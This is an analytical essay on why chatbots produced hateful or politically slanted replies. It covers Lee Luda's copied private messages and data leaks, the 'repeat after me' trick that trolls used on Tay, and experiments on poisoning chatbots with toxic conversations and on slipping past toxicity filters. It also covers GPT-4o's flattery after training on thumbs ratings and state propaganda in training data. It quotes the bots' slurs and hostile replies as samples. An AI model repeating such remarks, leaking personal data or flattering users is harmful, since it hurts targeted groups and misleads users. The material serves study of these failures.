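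By then users had posted many of Luda's replies. Bu's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues (Comprehensive)* reports that Luda called lesbians "disgusting" and "creepy" when asked about them, and answered a question about being disabled with "They have no choice but to die". Luda also said that Black people looked creepy and that the subway seats for pregnant women were disgusting. The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it 'really hates lesbians'* (2021) reports that it also used a racial slur and answered a question about trans people with "Yuck, I really hate them".

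These replies reached the public as screenshots, like BabyQ's, but there is much less reason to doubt them. Scatter Lab apologised for the discriminatory remarks and, as far as the press coverage shows, never called them fakes. Some men coaxed Luda into sexual conversations, and people debated whether to blame the users or the company. But at least in the quoted exchanges about minorities, users asked short, direct questions and got the discriminatory replies without coaxing.

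The firmest account of where the words came from is the decision of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission of 28 April 2021. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises it. Scatter Lab had two earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love, to which people submitted their private conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk. Science of Love analysed these to estimate how much affection there was between two people. The company used the messages to build Luda in two different ways:

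- It trained Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users.
- It put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a reply database, and Luda answered by selecting one of them.

On this account, Luda copied its replies from stored conversations and composed none of them. If it sent a racial slur, a real woman in her twenties had typed that slur to a friend or partner, though she may have been quoting someone else. Namgung Hoon, the head of Kakao Games, said at the time that Luda was not to blame for embodying the young generation's prejudices, which seems about right for the slur.

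Other replies are harder to interpret. "Yuck, I really hate them" doesn't identify "them". The woman who wrote it could have been talking about cockroaches, and Luda may have applied it to trans people, just as the invented bot applied a remark about football to politics. "Disgusting" and "creepy" are just as ambiguous. Luda could therefore have produced some of these answers from a database containing much less hatred of minorities than the screenshots suggest.

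However, the ranking may also have been prejudiced. The commission's account distinguishes the 100 million possible replies from the 9.4 billion messages used to train the algorithms. If people in those messages often reacted to the word "lesbian" with disgust, the software would have learned to match the word with disgusted replies. It could then have chosen "disgusting" because of that prejudice, even if the woman who originally wrote that reply was talking about a sandwich. Nobody has published the scores that would show which of these happened.

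Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, wrote on 8 January 2021 that keywords could not block every inappropriate conversation, which suggests that the company relied at least partly on a blocklist. Kim promised to train Luda to recognise bad language, with the first results due within the quarter, but the service closed on 11 January.

Research on Korean messenger chats supports Kim's point about the limits of keywords. Goo, Nam and Song (2022) collected unethical expressions from such chats and found that swearing was the most common, followed by hateful and discriminatory language, especially about nationality, race and gender. The hateful language was mostly in phrases or longer expressions rather than single words, and it tended to run through a whole conversation. A list of forbidden words will therefore miss much of it, though the list will catch much of the swearing. This is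 a good reason not to use private chats as a reply database with only such a list for protection, though Kim did not make that argument.

### Names and addresses

Luda also gave away personal information. Users reported that it mentioned real names, banks and detailed addresses. Some said that when they told it an ex-partner's pet name for them, it began to write like the ex. This is weak evidence of copying from the ex's messages, because a bot that copies the messages of young women in relationships will fairly often resemble a user's ex by coincidence. A real name with a real address is much stronger evidence.

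Scatter Lab at first said that it had de-identified all the data by deleting names, phone numbers, addresses, numbers and English text. According to Yonhap, it then conceded that its filter had missed some names, depending on the context. But the commission concluded that the company had taken no steps to delete or encrypt personal details in the messages it used for training.

Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, a comment in a Korean law journal, reports that the commission also objected to the use of messages in the reply database without pseudonymisation, which means replacing details that identify people. The two accounts therefore can't be reconciled just by supposing that the company cleaned only that database. A filter that removed many names but left others may not have met the legal standard. Park adds that finding and removing every personal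 detail in ordinary conversation is very difficult in practice. A person's name in Korean, as in English, can also be an everyday word.

Messages also leaked outside the chatbot. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab had AI models on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, together with 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences. These included 22 first names and 34 place names, along with people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers.

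### The penalty and the court case

The commission found eight violations of the privacy law and imposed penalties totaling 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. According to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, the total consisted of two kinds of penalty, one of 55.5 million won and the other of 47.8 million won. The total comes to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages the company used.

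Consent was the main issue. The apps' terms mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab treated anyone who logged in as having agreed. The commission decided that users could not have guessed from this phrase that a chatbot would send their messages to strangers. The company's other violations included collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent and keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts.

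The commission did not punish Scatter Lab for what Luda said about minorities, because its job was to enforce the privacy law and insults alone do not break that law. Its investigation therefore produced strong evidence about where the replies came from but very little about why the system selected the offensive ones.

Users also sued, and on 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for them, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court rejected the company's arguments that the data was sufficiently pseudonymised and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research, which would have removed the need for consent. It awarded 100,000 to 400,000 won per person, and Scatter Lab appealed, according to Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. At the lowest award, paying all 600,000 users would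 cost 60 billion won, nearly 600 times the regulator's penalty, though only those who sued were part of the case.

### The redesigned Luda

Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that, four days after closing the service, Scatter Lab decided to discard Luda's entire database and dialogue model once the official investigations were over. This was about the least the company could do for the people whose messages were in the database. If it carried out the plan, it also destroyed the records that could have shown where each offensive reply came from.

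Luda returned in October 2022 on the company's own platform, with a language model in place of the reply database. Lee describes the main changes in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. The new model composed its own sentences, which Scatter Lab said prevented Luda from repeating sentences that people had written. The company pseudonymised the training data and fine-tuned the model on principles of good conversation. It also added a model to detect abusive users and a system to penalise them. A checklist on chatbot ethics, which Scatter Lab had drawn up with a government ministry and two public bodies, guided the measures against abuse.

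The claim about repetition goes too far, since language models sometimes reproduce their training data word for word. Still, the redesign must have made copying much rarer. The bot had copied a private message in every reply, and after the redesign it would do so only occasionally and by accident, from data with the names removed.

Scatter Lab's only published safety figure is that 99.56% of Luda's replies were safe in random samples from a trial lasting about three weeks, against a target of 99%. About one reply in 227 was therefore unsafe. The company also reported that more users were exchanging over 300 messages on their first day. If 300 of those messages were Luda's, a user would see about 1.3 unsafe replies that day on average.

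The 99.56% figure is hard to interpret because Scatter Lab did its own checking and didn't explain in the announcement what counted as safe. A random sample also consists mostly of chat about topics like dinner and the weather, where almost any bot does well. The first Luda might have scored 98% or 99% on the same test, but no figure for it exists. It would have been more useful to put the questions from January 2021 to both versions, which only Scatter Lab could have done.

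Even a clear improvement would be hard to explain, because Scatter Lab changed several things at once. The new Luda could have been politer because of the fine-tuning, the cleaner data, or the risk of a penalty for people who tried to provoke it.

### How far a bad reply can be traced

Scatter Lab could have quickly traced an offensive reply from the first Luda to its source. An engineer could search the reply database for "Yuck, I really hate them" and read the original conversation to see whether it was about trans people or something else, such as cockroaches. If thousands of women had typed the same words, a log of the entries the bot used would identify the right one. The engineer could then delete that entry and ask the question again. If the new answer was not hostile, the entry had been necessary for the bad reply. If the bot returned another disgusted sentence, the fault more likely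 lay in how it matched replies to questions.

A reply from XiaoIce is harder to trace, because the engineer would first need to know whether it came from a stored pair, a news quotation or the neural generator. A stored pair would often come from one of XiaoIce's earlier conversations, where the reply might have been copied from a still earlier one, and so on back to a forum post from before 2014. The developers used information about the original web page when filtering, but the paper doesn't mention whether they kept that information each time a reply was copied from one conversation to the next.

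A language model's reply usually can't be traced to a single stored entry. A sentence such as "I really hate them" may occur thousands of times in the training data, and even if it never occurred there, the model could have composed it from other sentences about hating things. Finding a match therefore doesn't prove that it caused the reply. The equivalent of deleting the entry would be to retrain the model without the suspect text, which would be very expensive, and the retrained model might still produce the same insult in slightly different words.

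The ranking model inside a retrieval-based chatbot has the same problem on a smaller scale. It too consists of numbers adjusted to fit a huge number of messages, and no single message determines how it ranks replies. So the source of Luda's words could be traced with near certainty, but not the reason the model selected them.

All these checks require access to the company's records. When Scatter Lab replaced Luda's database with a language model, it protected its users' private messages much better, but it could no longer look up a bad reply and delete it.

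## Chatbots that repeat or learn from their users

If a chatbot stores its conversations, as XiaoIce did, its users may end up writing some of its future replies. Tay is the best-known warning about this. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it after 16 hours of racist and sexist tweets. There is surprisingly little evidence that Twitter users taught Tay to be a Nazi, though that is how people mostly remember it. Later experiments are better evidence of whether hostile users can spoil a chatbot.

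### Microsoft's account of Tay

*Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Tay used the technology behind XiaoIce, which had 20 million registered users in China by 2016. Tay's persona was an American woman aged 18 to 24. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave the company's fullest explanation in a blog post two days after the launch. Lee wrote that XiaoIce's success had made Microsoft wonder whether a similar bot would do as well in a very different culture. He said the company had built a lot of filtering into Tay and stress-tested the bot before putting it on Twitter, where Microsoft expected it to improve by talking to more people.

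Lee wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this attack. Lee apologised but did not explain the vulnerability.

Tay had at least some filtering. Reporters found that it gave safe, prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police had killed in 2014. But the filtering did not stop Tay from tweeting that Hitler was right.

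Tay sent about 93,000 tweets, or roughly 97 a minute if it sent them all in those 16 hours, so staff could not have checked them by hand. Microsoft deleted many of the worst afterwards. A week later it accidentally put Tay back online, and the bot tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police before the company took it down again.

Microsoft's other statements that week gave different explanations for Tay's behavior. In one, quoted by Snopes (2016), the company called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another, in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it blamed users for abusing Tay's "commenting skills". Both could be true, but the first suggests changing how the bot learns, while the second suggests removing a feature.

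### Repeating, learning and earlier data

Accounts of Tay often merge three explanations: users made it repeat their words on command, it adapted to what users wrote, and it drew on text Microsoft had collected before launch.

There is strong evidence that Tay repeated what users told it to say. According to a press report from that week, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Neff and Nagy describe a user getting it to repeat a white supremacist slogan this way. People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared the trick. Threads on 4chan show that users trolled Tay more or less at random from late morning, and that instructions for the command appeared just before 5 p.m.

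A chatbot can repeat a user's words without learning from them. In a screenshot that leaves out the user's request, a tweet Tay was told to repeat looks exactly like its own opinion. It isn't publicly known whether a programmer built in Tay's ability to repeat text on request or Tay picked it up from its data.

The evidence that Tay learned from its users is mostly what Microsoft said the chatbot would do. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a claim on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". The sentence adds that this would make the experience more personal for the user, so it may mean only that Tay adapted to each person separately. That would be much less dangerous than letting one person's words affect Tay's replies to everyone else.

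Proving that trolls corrupted Tay's replies to other people would require a phrase that one user taught it and that it later sent, unprompted, to another. Nobody seems to have published a pair of tweets showing this. A later account in the AI Incident Database says that Tay absorbed the trolls' language. Its example is Tay's reply to a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The user had not prompted Tay to mention Hitler, but nothing shows that a troll had taught it any part of the reply.

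Learning is still plausible. According to Neff and Nagy, XiaoIce and Tay could both store conversations, search them and rank the possible answers. Such a bot can add a new message to its database in seconds without retraining, so 16 hours would have been plenty of time to learn from users. Tay also tweeted "i love feminism now", which seems inconsistent with its other remarks about women. A bot that was copying or agreeing with its users might well contradict itself.

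According to Tay's information page, Microsoft built the chatbot by "mining relevant public data" and using material from a staff that included improvisational comedians (The Washington Times, 2016). Microsoft never identified the public data. Journalists who tried Tay in its first hours already found it rude and willing to take sides, so some of this behavior probably came from its design.

When a user asked Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied, "It was made up." The reply could have come from a Holocaust denier's post in the public data or from a troll earlier that day. Tay could also have matched a harmless reply about a celebrity rumour to the wrong question, as may have happened with some of Lee Luda's replies.

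Repetition is the best supported of the three explanations and fits Lee's description of an attack on a specific vulnerability, but it can't explain the replies about Gervais and the Holocaust. Microsoft could easily have used its logs to count how many of the offensive tweets followed a request to repeat something, but it never published a figure. It also didn't disclose how, or how quickly, one user's messages could change Tay's replies to another user.

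### How users understood Tay

Neff and Nagy studied how people perceived Tay, not why it went wrong. They collected 1,000 tweets about the bot, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes and then compared their interpretations with each other.

They found two broad reactions. Some users saw Tay as a victim, a naive creature that Twitter, millennials or people in general had corrupted. One user asked why Microsoft should apologise when Tay had only "held up a mirror". Others saw Tay as a threat and compared it with the killer machines in the *Terminator* films.

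People who saw Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a victim blamed its users, while those who saw it as a threat blamed technology in general. Neither group put much blame on Microsoft. The game designer Zoe Quinn, whom Tay insulted, criticized its designers more directly, tweeting that designers who don't ask how their product could hurt someone have failed.

Neff and Nagy find both reactions unsatisfying and propose the term "symbiotic agency", meaning that a bot's behaviour comes from the software and its users together. People who expected Tay to mirror society asked it about Hitler and Trump, and their questions shaped what it said. This is a sensible description of the affair, but it gives engineers little help in deciding what to fix. The study doesn't report how common each reaction was, and it sampled people who commented on Tay's behaviour, who may not have been the people who attacked it.

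The idea of the mirror also needs qualifying, because a tweet that Tay repeated on command is evidence only about the person who typed it, and a few trolls can produce many such tweets. Microsoft still had good reason to expect trolls. Neff and Nagy cite research from as early as 2001 in which people were rude to chatbots and tried to dominate them.

### Censorship and the comparison with XiaoIce

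By then, XiaoIce had been talking to people in China for nearly two years without a comparable scandal. Some of the press called it the "nicer" or "kinder" chatbot, according to an essay from Santa Clara University. Neff and Nagy write that functionally similar code became a "racist sociopath" among American users but behaved well on Chinese networks.

Censorship is one possible explanation. A bot that copies the speech around it tends to be about as offensive as that speech. Chinese platforms delete a great deal of political material, and their users know that the authorities can punish them for what they write. The text a Chinese bot collects and the messages it receives should therefore be tamer than on Twitter. If so, XiaoIce could manage with a weak filter because state censorship had already limited what people wrote.

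The 2017 removals count against this argument, at least in its simple form. Years of censorship did not prevent BabyQ from answering "No" when asked if it loved the Communist Party. If the screenshots are genuine, XiaoIce itself said that its China dream was to go to America. Censorship may still have made such answers rare, and a handful in billions of conversations would be a good record. But nobody has measured how often XiaoIce gave them, or how often it would have done so in an uncensored country.

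The comparison also uses two different standards. Tay caused a scandal by making racist and antisemitic remarks, whereas the Chinese bots caused one by expressing political disloyalty. Microsoft would not have taken Tay offline for saying that it didn't love the Democratic Party. Political censorship doesn't particularly protect against insults to women or foreigners, so XiaoIce may have made many remarks that would have embarrassed Microsoft in the United States.

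Other differences could explain the results even if censorship had no effect. Tay's replies were more public than XiaoIce's conversations, so one bad tweet could reach thousands of people and attract more trolls. Tay also had the repeat command and drew attention from 4chan users. A fair test would put the same bot on similar services in both countries, and nobody has done this.

### Experiments with hostile users

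In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) measured how much hostile conversation it takes to make a chatbot's replies hostile. They tested two small chatbots. They made the first, DD-BART, by fine-tuning a general language model on everyday dialogues. The second was a small version of Meta's BlenderBot, which Meta had fine-tuned on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy and knowledge.

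Other chatbots simulated the users, some friendly and some hostile. The researchers retrained each bot to imitate the users' side of 60,000 exchanges, then sent it new messages and had a classifier count the toxic replies. The table shows the highest rate of toxic replies among the three kinds of hostile user they tried.

| Conversations with hostile messages | DD-BART, polite message | DD-BART, abusive message | BlenderBot, polite message | BlenderBot, abusive message |
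|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 13.8% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 31.8% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 43.2% |

A small amount of hostile data mainly changed how the bots answered abusive users. With 1% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to about one in seven abusive messages but only about one in 800 polite ones. A company that tested its bot only with polite messages could easily miss damage that trolls would quickly find.

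BlenderBot gave toxic replies to polite messages less often, and Weeks and colleagues suspect that its carefully chosen fine-tuning data is the reason. But it was also a larger model and talked to different simulated users, so the experiment can't confirm this. The true rates were probably higher than those in the table, because the classifier was set to avoid false alarms and missed about a third of toxic messages in tests.

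Filtering worked well against attackers who made no effort to avoid it. With 30% of conversations poisoned, removing toxic messages before retraining cut DD-BART's toxic replies to abusive messages from 60.5% to 5.9%. Checking its replies as well lowered the rate to 5.4%. When attackers disguised their wording to get past classifiers, the rate was 36.7% with the first defence alone and 18.2% with both. Perspective, a widely used toxicity filter, caught only 17% of the hostile messages at its recommended setting, so the researchers had to make it stricter.

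A bot can learn from such data to agree with toxic messages as well as to use toxic words. *Optimus* (2025) covers both behaviors in its study of three chatbots fine-tuned on partly toxic data.

Looking at who sent a message can help when a chatbot learns from its users. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied users who label messages as safe or unsafe. A company might use these labels to train a safety classifier. When all the users were honest, the classifier misclassified 4% of test messages. When half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, it misclassified 31%.

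The researchers then tried to remove the bad labels. One of their methods gives each labelled message a trust score that depends partly on the same user's other messages:

score = α × (trust in this message) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other messages)

A message's trust is high when a model trained without that message agrees with the user's label, and α sets how much this trust counts relative to the average for the user's other messages. Suppose α is 0.5, the threshold for keeping a message is 0.5, and two users send the same doubtful message, which has a trust of 0.6. The first user's other messages average 0.9, so the message scores 0.75 and the system keeps it. The second user's other messages average 0.2, so the message scores 0.4 and the system discards it.

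This method cut the error rate from 31% to 15%. The best method, which discarded all messages from the worst users and suspicious messages from everyone else, cut it to 12%. Even with perfect knowledge of which labels were wrong, the error rate would have been 8%, because removing them leaves less data to learn from.

Every method failed against one kind of troll, who sent only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe. Ordinary training made errors on 21% of messages, and the methods that looked at users' records did worse, with errors on 28% to 38%. Ju and colleagues consider such trolls realistic. Scores based on a user's record would presumably also be less reliable for people who open a new account every few messages, since each account would have little record to judge.

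### BlenderBot 3

Meta applied these ideas in BlenderBot 3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could search the web and store notes on what a user had told it. Meta released it to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022 as a research demonstration. In their paper *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) mention Tay as an example of what hostile users can do.

BlenderBot 3 users could give each message a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, they could choose a reason, such as "Rude / Inappropriate", and suggest what the bot should have done. Meta planned to retrain the bot on this feedback later in large batches instead of letting it learn during conversations, which gave Meta time to discard or give less weight to feedback from suspicious users. During conversations, a classifier and a keyword list checked both the user's message and the bot's reply,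 and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe.

Shuster and colleagues had already tested several kinds of feedback with paid workers. The previous BlenderBot gave good responses 33% of the time. Training on written comments raised this to 37%, and training on corrections to the step that had failed, such as a web search, raised it to 42%. Thumbs ratings are easy to collect but contain little information about how to improve a response. Combining them with the corrections gave 47%.

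Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that, within days of its launch, BlenderBot 3 was repeating Jewish stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. The public had corrupted Tay, but users could not have taught BlenderBot 3 these views for everyone, because the model hadn't been retrained. The views must have come either from its earlier training data, which included Reddit discussions, or from web pages it had found or something the user had said in the same conversation.

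Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of fundamental AI research, responded in Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that users had flagged about 290 of 260,000 messages (0.11%) as inappropriate. In an earlier, much smaller sample, the rate was 0.16%.

Those figures count complaints, not offensive replies. Only a quarter of participants gave feedback, and trolls who provoke the bot into saying something vile have little reason to report it. Meta later paid people to rate a sample of the conversations. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues report that 0.6% of the bot's replies in ordinary conversations and 2.4% in hostile ones were inappropriate. About 30% of participants were hostile. If they sent as many messages each as everyone else, the overall rate was about 1.1%, or ten times what the complaints suggested.

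In a sample that Ju and colleagues studied, users were much ruder than the bot. Paid raters judged 31% of users' messages to be poor, and 42% of those poor messages, or about 13% of all users' messages, to be rude or inappropriate. A bot that simply imitated its users would have had many rude messages to learn from.

Meta instead used people's ratings to retrain the model, making well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Raters judged 94.4% of the new version's replies to be good, compared with 85.3% for the old one, and Xu and colleagues report that it was also safer in difficult conversations. Because Meta used the paid raters' judgements as well as the public's, these results don't show that a chatbot can safely learn from the public alone.

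### Conversations as training data in 2025 and 2026

Large companies now generally save conversations to train later versions, as Meta did. OpenAI uses ordinary users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, and excludes business customers' data by default. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their chats. The companies publish little about how they select conversations or detect hostile users.

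A current chatbot can pick up offensive language without being retrained, because its input includes the conversation so far and sometimes saved notes or other people's posts, as when Grok echoed posts on X in 2025. This is closer to Tay's repeat command than to learning. If the model hasn't changed, the effect normally disappears once that text is no longer in the input.

Learning from feedback can also go wrong when users are sincere. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after a few days because it flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the training that had kept flattery in check. Many of those ratings presumably came from ordinary people who liked being agreed with, so a troll detector would probably not have removed them.

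## How web text shapes what a language model says

The stereotypes about Jews that BlenderBot 3 repeated may well have come from its training data, since many web pages contain them. A language model can pick up an attitude from its training data even if nobody meant to teach it.

### Nine answers to one

Suppose the training data contains the question "Is the mayor honest?" ten times. Nine times the next word is "No" and once it is "Yes". Let p be the probability that the model gives to "No", which leaves 1 − p for "Yes". Training minimises the average of −log of the probability the model gave to the word people actually wrote, which here is

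−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

This average is lowest when 0.9/p = 0.1/(1 − p), so p = 0.9. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for a model that rates the two answers as equally likely, 0.33 at p = 0.9 and 0.47 at p = 0.99. For a model that was certain of "No", the average would be infinite, because one person wrote "Yes".

The trained model therefore answers "No" nine times in ten and "Yes" once in ten, whether or not the mayor is honest. If a hundred people ask, about ten will get "Yes", and any of them could post a screenshot.

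The company running the chatbot can change these odds without retraining the model. Most systems have a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the model answers "No" 98.8% of the time, and that share approaches 100% as T approaches 0. A low temperature makes rare insults even rarer, but if the most likely answer is a prejudiced one, the model will give it nearly every time.

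In real training data, each answer appears alongside other text, and the model learns from that text too. If the nine "No"s come from a forum full of swearing and the "Yes" comes from the town's website, the model will mostly answer "No" to a rude question and "Yes" to a formal one.

The language of the question can matter in the same way. Suppose the townspeople have their own language, in which they also wrote nine "No"s and one "Yes". The mayor's office then publishes nine press releases in that language that answer "Yes", which brings "Yes" to ten out of 19, or 53%. If the office also gets five of the "No"s deleted, the share rises to ten out of 14, or 71%. A visitor who asks in English still gets "No" nine times in ten if the model keeps the two languages apart, which real models do only partly.

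Chatbots also get questions that never appeared in their training data, such as "Would you buy a used car from the mayor?" The model relies on what it learned from similar text, but the formula doesn't predict which text will count as similar. Fine-tuning then changes the probabilities. Researchers therefore have to test how closely a real model follows its training text.

### Offensive language

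In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues tested how readily the language models of the time produced toxic text. They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages linked from Reddit, cut each sentence in half and had each model write 25 continuations of the first half, each up to 20 tokens long. The classifier Perspective scored the continuations, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

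| Model | Text behind it | After a harmless opening | After a toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | Web pages, books and Wikipedia | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, set to write like a web page | Mixed | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, set to write like Wikipedia | Mixed | 44% | 82% |

Counting the worst of 25 continuations makes the models look worse than counting a single one would. If every harmless opening were equally risky, a 50% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean that only 2.7% of single continuations were toxic. Some openings were riskier than others, so the average was somewhat higher.

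The openings were also unusual because Gehman and colleagues deliberately took half of them from sentences that Perspective rated as toxic overall. Only about 22,000 of the openings were toxic by themselves, so at least 27,000 of the 77,000 harmless ones, or about a third, must have come from toxic sentences. For those, an abusive continuation was often an accurate guess at what the writer had written next.

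Perspective makes mistakes too. The researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's continuations themselves and agreed with Perspective 80% of the time. Perspective and similar classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of sentences that merely mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man".

These rates alone don't show that the training data was to blame, but an experiment by Gehman and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents. For harmless openings, the rate fell from 48% to 23% after training on non-toxic documents and rose to 77% after training on toxic ones. With no opening, it fell from 33% to 9% and rose to 93%, respectively. Both retrained versions started from the same model, so the difference came from the text they were retrained on.

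Even after extra training on clean documents, GPT-2 gave at least one toxic continuation to nearly a quarter of harmless openings, so that training had weakened what it learned earlier without removing it. Blocking the words on a list of slurs and swearwords had much less effect, lowering the rate from 48% to 43%.

The opening also raised the rate for every model in the table. *GLaM* (2021), about a Google language model, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the text before them. A rude user is therefore more likely to get a rude reply even if the model hasn't learned anything from that user.

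None of these models had the fine-tuning that current chatbots get, so the rates are poor estimates of how often today's products insult people. They are still useful as a historical record and as evidence that pretraining text matters.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Political attitudes are harder to measure because researchers have no generally accepted way to score disloyalty. One approach is to train two systems in the same way, one on text from more censored sources and the other on text from less censored sources, then compare them.

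*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares Baidu Baike and Chinese-language Wikipedia as training text. Baidu Baike is about 16 times larger. It reviews every edit before publication, requires editors to register their real names, and accepts only government media as sources on subjects such as national leaders. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the June Fourth Movement, the 1989 Beijing protests that the army crushed, the site returned an error. China has blocked Chinese Wikipedia since 2015.

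The systems they compared were word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Software learns them from text and gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar company. To measure the attitude attached to a word such as "democracy", Yang and Roberts calculated

score = (average similarity to favourable words) − (average similarity to unfavourable words)

In one version, the favourable words were about stability and prosperity and the unfavourable ones about chaos and decline, which are common themes of Communist Party propaganda. Word vectors from Baidu Baike scored democracy (effect size −0.50), freedom (−0.62) and collective action such as protests (−0.66) lower than those from Wikipedia did, and the Communist Party higher (+1.05). By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. When the researchers used a general list of positive and negative words instead,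 the difference for freedom disappeared, but the difference for the Communist Party grew.

Oddly, on the general list, the vectors for dissidents from Baidu Baike were no more negative than those from Wikipedia and looked somewhat more positive. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike had too little text about these people for the software to learn a clear positive or negative association. Censorship had apparently removed official condemnation as well as praise. Of the 18 dissidents they checked, 12 had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller.

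Yang and Roberts then used the vectors to build classifiers that labelled news headlines as positive or negative. The classifiers differed only in their vectors, since all of them learned from the same set of about 2,600 labelled headlines. On about 9,200 other headlines, all containing politically relevant words, the best classifier was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu Baike's vectors and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have seen little difference between them.

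But the two sets of vectors led to different errors. Classifiers using Baidu Baike's vectors rated headlines about freedom, democracy and protests more negatively than those using Wikipedia's, and headlines about people the party admires more positively. One headline reported that Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human labellers and a classifier with Wikipedia's vectors rated it positive, while the same classifier with Baidu Baike's vectors rated it negative. The ratings did not differ consistently for headlines about surveillance, the party itself or historical events.

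Since everything else was the same, the encyclopedias' text caused the different labels. It is less certain that censorship caused the differences in the text. The two sites also have different writers and cover different subjects, and Yang and Roberts acknowledge they can't separate these influences. Censorship may itself affect who chooses to write for each site.

### State media in the training data

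Five years later, Yang and Roberts were part of a larger team that looked for the same effect in chatbots. The team's six linked studies appeared in *Nature* as *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

The first study searched for Chinese propaganda in public training data. The Chinese government sends newspapers scripted articles to print, and the researchers had 530,694 articles traced to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping, and called the combined set state-coordinated media. They compared it with CulturaX, a public collection of web text with about 189 million documents in Chinese.

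Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences to suggest copying. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the cut-off. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, reaching 24% for one set of keywords. It was close to the average for documents about football and the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the copied text.

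The state media matches outnumbered documents from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one. That comparison is a little unfair, because it counts copies of state media anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to one.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised this material. The researchers took 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media and gave five models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text.

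A model can complete a phrase correctly just because the ending is predictable, but by the team's measure, the state phrases were less predictable than the comparison phrases. The companies had therefore very probably trained on this text, whether they knew it or not. Neither study tested whether training on it affected the models' opinions.

### Adding state media to a model

The third study did test that. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, a language model from Meta that anyone can download and modify, in a version with 13 billion parameters. They continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds:

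- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar subjects and from the same years
- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that resembled the state-coordinated articles

The researchers then gave every version the same fine-tuning in English so that it could answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the one from Llama 2 without the extra pretraining.

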